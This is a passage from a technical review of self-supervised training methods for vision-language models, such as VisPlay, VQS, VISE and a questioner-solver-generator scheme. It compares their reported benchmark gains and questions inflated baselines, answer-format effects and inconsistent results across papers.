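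Some recent models can generate images as well as interpret them. *Ask, Solve, Generate* (Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) trained three such models on about 10,000 unlabelled images, with self-generated labels for both abilities. The method has a questioner, a solver and a generator, which produces images. Each role is a small set of weights added to the same frozen model. Training alternates between three steps of question answering and two of image generation.

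The question-answering steps reward the solver for agreement and the questioner for moderate disagreement, much as in EvoLMM, but the solver's answers come from seven wordings of the prompt. These answers are often all the same even when the model is unsure, so the method also measures the entropy of each of the first five answer tokens and ranks the highest value against those from recent questions. A question with an unusually uncertain token counts as hard. On BLIP3o-8B, one of the three models, removing this measure cut the gain on MMMU, a test with college-level questions, from 2.2 points to 0.4.

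A drawing step works as follows:

1. The solver writes a caption for a real image.
2. The questioner writes questions about that image, and the solver's answers become the reference answers.
3. The generator draws several candidate images from the caption alone.
4. The solver answers the same questions about each candidate.
5. The solver also writes a caption for each candidate, which a program compares with the original caption.

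The reward for a candidate is

$$R = 0.65\,S_{\text{fid}} + 0.20\,S_{\text{cyc}} + 0.10\,S_{\text{div}} - 0.20\,S_{\text{ctr}}$$

where $S_{\text{fid}}$ measures how well the answers match the reference answers and $S_{\text{cyc}}$ how well the caption and the candidate match the original caption. $S_{\text{div}}$ rewards candidates that differ from one another, and $S_{\text{ctr}}$ penalises a "yes" where the reference answer is "no", or the reverse. Some versions compute part of $S_{\text{cyc}}$ with a frozen model of the CLIP type, so the signal is not always entirely self-generated.

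A mistake about the real photograph does not necessarily harm the generator. If the solver calls a green banana yellow, the caption describes a yellow banana, and a generator that draws one has followed the caption correctly. Mistakes about the drawing are more serious. If the caption specifies three mugs, the generator draws four, and the solver overlooks one, the faulty drawing gets full credit for the count. The generator receives only the caption, so when a question concerns a detail the caption leaves out, a matching answer is partly luck.

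The same method improved all three models, although they generate images in very different ways. GenEval tests whether generated images show the requested objects in the requested numbers, colours and positions.

| Model | How it draws | MMMU | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3o-8B | Removes noise in steps (diffusion) | 50.6 → 52.8 | 84 → 87 |
| BAGEL | Follows a learned path from noise to image (rectified flow) | 55.3 → 58.8 | 82 → 85 |
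| VARGPT-v1.1 | Predicts image tokens one after another | 48.6 → 51.6 | 53 → 56 |

This is good evidence that the recipe carries over between architectures. The MMMU gains also suggest some transfer to new kinds of image, because the training pool came mostly from general photo collections. The TextVQA gains of 2.1 to 2.8 points are weaker evidence of such transfer, since the pool included TextVQA images.

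Whether better understanding leads to better drawing is a separate question. Thawkar and colleagues trained BLIP3o-8B with each half of the method alone.

| Steps used in training | MMMU | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50.6 | 84 |
| Question answering only | 52.5 | 83 |
| Drawing only | 50.6 | 86 |
| Both | 52.8 | 87 |

Training the solver to answer questions did not by itself improve image generation, but using the solver to judge the images did. Without the reward for matching answers, GenEval stayed at 84. Training the generator with an untrained solver gave most of the gain, reaching 86, and training the solver as well added one point. That point is no larger than the drop after question-answering training alone, which is probably noise because the generator's weights did not change in that run. The claim that a better solver makes a better teacher is plausible, but this experiment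 supports it only weakly.

Thawkar and colleagues acknowledge that the solver's quality limits the supervision. The generator gets no useful correction for errors the solver can't detect, and it can learn to repeat drawings that the solver misreads. Having people check the solver's answers on generated images would show how severe this limit is. The largest gains on BLIP3o-8B were in two skills that are easy to check with short questions. Counting rose from 63% to 71%, and drawing two requested objects rose from 85% to 93%.

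Training is also limited by what the generator can already draw. VARGPT-v1.1 placed objects correctly only 13% of the time before training and 15% afterwards. If it made three independent attempts per prompt, the number used for BLIP3o-8B, all three would be wrong about two-thirds of the time, and even a perfect solver would have no correct image to reward.

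## How large the measured gains are

Researchers usually report larger gains for their own methods than other teams do. The gap is widest for VisPlay. In He and colleagues' own tests, three rounds of self-questioning raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 30.61 to 47.27. In the comparison Heakl and colleagues published alongside VQS, VisPlay raised the average score of Qwen3-VL-2B from 59.22 to 59.48.

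These two gains aren't directly comparable. The models come from different generations, and the averages cover seven and ten benchmarks respectively, with only the college-level test MMMU in both. He et al. had a language model judge whether each answer was correct, while Heakl et al. used the default settings of lmms-eval, a public program for testing VLMs.

VisPlay's printed averages are also unreliable. The plain mean of the seven scores rises from 30.2 to 48.8 for the 3B model and from 40.4 to 49.9 for the 7B model. For the third model, MiMo-VL-7B, the mean falls from 52.4 to 51.3, but the paper reports a rise from 43.56 to 45.69. The version published at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, repeats the 2025 preprint's scores.

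### One model, two starting scores

Xu and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they ran a version of VisPlay on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models He and colleagues used, with the same collection of images. The two papers share five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Start (He and colleagues) | Start (Xu and colleagues) | VisPlay's gain (He and colleagues) | VisPlay's gain (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
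| MMMU | 23.10 | 49.71 | +15.17 | +3.38 |
| MM-Vet | 44.95 | 51.83 | +1.38 | +4.59 |
| RealWorldQA | 57.52 | 57.12 | +12.15 | +1.96 |
| MathVerse | 33.78 | 40.48 | +5.36 | +2.62 |
| MathVision | 24.05 | 23.21 | +7.10 | −0.40 |
| Mean | 36.7 | 44.5 | +8.2 | +2.4 |

The rerun of VisPlay produced less than a third of the original gain, but it may not be an exact copy. Its results are identical to those of RISE with long turns and no supervisor or skill balancing, so Xu and colleagues apparently used their own code with those two parts switched off.

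The starting scores on MMMU are strange. He and colleagues describe the test as four-choice questions, so random guessing should score about 25%. A capable 7B model that scores 23.10 is probably losing marks for something other than wrong answers. VisPlay reached 38.27 after training, but Xu and colleagues measured a score 11 points higher for the same model before any self-training, and Thawakar and colleagues measured 51.11.

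Copying scores from one paper into another can mislead readers. Sunil and colleagues' results table lists 38.27 for VisPlay and 51.11 for the untrained model, with a note that a language model judged VisPlay's answers. A reader who missed the note would conclude that VisPlay had lowered the model's score by about 13 points.

The difference in starting scores could come from the prompt, the way the final answer was extracted, a limit on answer length or the choice of questions. The use of a judge doesn't explain it, since He and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used one. Starting scores can differ even when teams use the same test program. Thawakar and colleagues and Heakl and colleagues both used lmms-eval, but Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scored 56.87 on ScienceQA before training in Thawakar and colleagues' tests and 91.80 in Heakl and colleagues' tests. The difference is about 35 points, while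 each team's method improved the model's ScienceQA score by less than two.

### Learning the format

A low starting score can also inflate a gain, because self-training teaches the model how to present its answers. VisPlay's solver, for example, earns nothing unless a program can extract its final answer. If the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong, then

$$\text{measured score} = \text{share of answers that are readable} \times \text{accuracy on those answers}.$$

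If the 7B model can correctly answer 49.71% of the MMMU questions, a measured score of 23.10 would mean that 46% of its answers were readable, and a score of 38.27 would mean that 77% were. The whole 15-point gain could then come from clearer formatting, without any improvement in reading images. Xu and colleagues compare methods by their gains over each paper's own baseline, but this doesn't remove the problem, because formatting errors lower the baseline and disappear during training.

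Training the 7B solver on questions from an untrained questioner produced 12 of the 15 points gained on MMMU. This fits well with the explanation that the solver is learning the answer format, since any training that requires a readable answer would teach the format, regardless of question quality.

Other results don't fit the formatting explanation. VisPlay also reports training the 7B model with GRPO on human-made questions and gold answers, which should teach the format at least as well, but that model reached only 39.8 on MMMU. Something else in the setup probably lowers every MMMU score, before and after training. On RealWorldQA and MathVision, the two teams' starting scores differ by less than a point, yet VisPlay reports much larger gains. Formatting therefore plausibly explains part of VisPlay's improvement, but nobody has shown how much. A training run that rewarded any correctly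 formatted answer, whatever its content, would measure this directly.

### HallusionBench scores above 90

HallusionBench consists of yes-or-no questions designed to expose hallucinations and visual illusions. The score of VisPlay's 3B model rose from 32.81 to 90.54, with a peak of 94.95 after the second round, and the 7B model's score rose from 66.88 to 92.32. He et al. interpret the 3B result as evidence of much better factual grounding.

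The 3B model's starting score is well below the 50% a coin flip would give, which again suggests that the judge couldn't read some of its answers. If half the answers were readable and 65% of those were right, the model would score about 33%. Learning the format could then raise its score to the mid-60s. Training on questions from an untrained questioner raised it to 64.88%, and training on gold answers raised it to 67.4%.

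The rise from there to above 90 needs another explanation. If the gain is real, the 7B model became far better at rejecting false statements than a copy trained on gold answers, which scored 66.6, while doing worse than that copy on five of the other six benchmarks. The scores also fluctuate. The 7B model scored 80.34 after one round, 67.72 after two and 92.32 after three, and MiMo-VL-7B finished almost 13 points below where it began. Finding out what changed would require rereading the models' answers.

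HallusionBench alone accounts for 44% of VisPlay's total gain at 3B and 38% at 7B. He et al. call VisPlay competitive with training on human-made data and gold answers, and the two averages across all seven benchmarks are within two points of each other. Without HallusionBench, training on the human-made data is ahead by 1.8 points at 3B and 5.2 at 7B.

### Six methods on the same models

Heakl and colleagues avoid some of these problems by starting every method from the same models and testing it on the same ten benchmarks. The table shows the average gains. The second column gives the mean gain on a 7B or 8B model, recalculated from the individual scores in each method's own paper. For Vision-Zero, it uses the six gains that Xu and colleagues quote from the original paper. The benchmarks in that column differ between methods.

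| Method | Own paper, 7B or 8B | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 59.22 | 66.70 | 68.81 |
| VisPlay | +9.5 | +0.26 | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| Vision-Zero | +2.3 | +0.78 | +0.49 | +0.65 |
| EvoLMM | +1.3 | +0.32 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| iReasoner | +1.5 | +0.45 | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| VISE | +1.1 | +1.01 | +1.04 | +0.66 |
| VQS | +2.4 | +3.18 | +2.32 | +2.43 |

None of the earlier methods gains much more than a point. The comparison reports no margins of error, so the differences among VisPlay, EvoLMM and iReasoner may be due to chance.

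The tests were not independent, because the teams with the most to gain supplied most of the evidence. On seven of the ten benchmarks, the scores of the earlier methods match those that Venkatraman and colleagues published with VISE, so that team apparently ran most of the tests. All seven VISE authors also worked on EvoLMM, and one of them, Salman Khan, is an author of VQS. It counts in their favour that EvoLMM finished near the bottom of a comparison that its own developers had largely run.

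At 2B, VISE gained 2.0 points on average on the seven shared benchmarks but lost about 1.2 on the three added ones, LogicVista, MMStar and SEED-Bench. Its developers reported no losses on any of the twelve question-answering benchmarks they chose. At 4B and 8B, every method except VQS lost points on both MMStar and SEED-Bench. A method can look uniformly helpful because nobody has tested it on the skills it weakens. EvoLMM, which trains on charts and diagrams, gained 3.59 points on ScienceQA at 2B but lost 2.73 on OK-VQA, which asks about photographs and requires outside knowledge.

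VQS's own average also depends heavily on two benchmarks, ScienceQA and MMMU.

| | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQS's gain on ScienceQA | +7.39 | +5.60 | +3.77 |
| VQS's gain on MMMU | +7.86 | +9.61 | +7.44 |
| Share of the total gain from these two | 48% | 66% | 46% |
| VQS's average gain on the other eight | +2.1 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| VISE's average gain on the other eight | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

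VQS stays ahead of VISE on the other eight benchmarks, but at 4B its lead shrinks to half a point. Heakl and colleagues attribute the two large gains to practice in combining several facts, a skill their templates are designed to teach. Learning the multiple-choice answer format could also contribute, but it is probably not the main cause, because MMBench is also multiple-choice and rose by only 0.51 points at 4B.

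As in the VisPlay reruns, Vision-Zero's gains are smaller in another group's results than in its own paper. On five benchmarks with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gains that Xu and colleagues quote from the Vision-Zero paper average 2.6 points, while the scores that Thawakar and colleagues list imply a gain of 0.1. Part of this difference may come from the choice of version, because Thawakar and colleagues used the one trained on simple computer-generated scenes.

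### RISE's results

RISE does not appear in that comparison. Xu and colleagues report that it raised the weighted average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 48.17 to 52.26 and that of Qwen3-VL-8B from 53.38 to 57.37. Another model, Qwen3-Max, judged the answers.

Three quarters of the gain on Qwen2.5-VL came in the first 20 of 60 steps, as one would expect if the model was mostly learning the format. Xu and colleagues instead suggest that progress slowed later because the solver usually gave the majority answer by then and had little left to learn from the votes. Qwen3-VL-8B improved more evenly, by 1.79, 0.98 and 1.22 points in the three stages, which is harder to explain by formatting.

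RISE reports a gain of 3.99 points on Qwen3-VL-8B and VQS reports 2.43, but these figures don't show which method is better because the two papers share only one benchmark, MMMU. On MMMU, RISE raised the model's score from 55.31 to 59.63, and VQS raised it from 50.12 to 57.56. VQS has the larger gain there and RISE the higher final score, but the starting scores for the same model differ by about five points, so the MMMU results don't show which method is better either.

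### Larger models and other families

Most of these experiments use open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Venkatraman and colleagues went up to 32 billion, and Thawakar and colleagues tested one model with 72 billion. Venkatraman and colleagues conclude that gains shrink as models grow, as do Heakl and colleagues. This is mostly true of gains measured in points, but larger models start with fewer errors, so a gain of the same number of points removes a larger share of them.

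| Method | Model size | Starting average | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQS | 2B | 59.2 | 3.2 | 7.8% |
| VQS | 4B | 66.7 | 2.3 | 7.0% |
| VQS | 8B | 68.8 | 2.4 | 7.8% |
| VISE | 2B | 66.8 | 1.7 | 5.3% |
| VISE | 4B | 72.7 | 2.0 | 7.3% |
| VISE | 8B | 75.0 | 1.1 | 4.5% |
| VISE | 32B | 78.9 | 1.0 | 4.9% |
| EvoLMM | 7B | 65.3 | 1.3 | 3.7% |
| EvoLMM | 72B | 73.2 | 1.5 | 5.6% |

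There is no steady decline by this measure. The VISE rows cover its twelve question-answering benchmarks and the EvoLMM rows cover eight other benchmarks, so the table can show a trend within each method but can't be used to rank the methods.

Hallucination is an exception. VISE lowered the object-level CHAIR score by 5.0 points for the 2B model but by only 0.4 for the 32B model, from 10.9% to 10.4%. The larger model still had plenty of errors to correct, but they may be errors that the blur test can't detect.

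VQS also improved Gemma3-12B by 1.77 points, InternVL3-8B by 1.51 and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision by 1.84. All three gains are smaller than those on Qwen3-VL, the model family on which Heakl and colleagues developed the method.

In EvoLMM's published scores, InternVL3-8B, Gemma3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision all gained exactly 2.00 points on MathVista, 1.08 on MathVision, 1.30 on MathVerse and 0.99 on MMMU. Three different models would be very unlikely to improve by identical amounts on four separate tests. Until someone explains or repeats these measurements, they are poor evidence that the method works across model families.

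### Repeated rounds

Methods that generate their own questions could in principle keep improving a model for many rounds. VQS has the most encouraging result, with gains on the 2B model of 3.18 points after one cycle, 3.41 after two and 3.84 after three, all on the same images. The third cycle added more than the second, so the improvement had not yet levelled off.

In each new cycle, the templates produce new questions, which join those from earlier cycles. The current model answers every question eight times, and a question's chance of selection depends on the share $s$ of correct answers:

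$$w(s) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{s - 0.5}{0.15}\right)^2\right)$$

A question that the model gets right four times out of eight has a weight of 1. Three or five correct answers give a weight of 0.5, two or six give 0.06, and none or eight give zero. Favouring evenly split questions is safer here than in VisPlay, because the labels don't come from votes.

The later gains were also spread more evenly across benchmarks. ScienceQA and MMMU accounted for 48% of the total gain from the first cycle but only about a quarter of the gain from the next two. MMStar was the only benchmark whose score was highest at the end of the first cycle. However, each cycle also added 96 training steps, and the selection rule applied only from the second cycle on. Training for 288 steps on the first cycle's questions would show whether the later gains came from new questions or just from more training.

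VisPlay's scores change much less regularly from round to round. On plain averages, its 7B model lost 3.0 points in the second round and gained 9.0 in the third, while MiMo-VL-7B gained 2.9 and then lost 2.5. With changes this large, the result depends heavily on when training stops, and choosing the best round by its benchmark score would overstate the gain.
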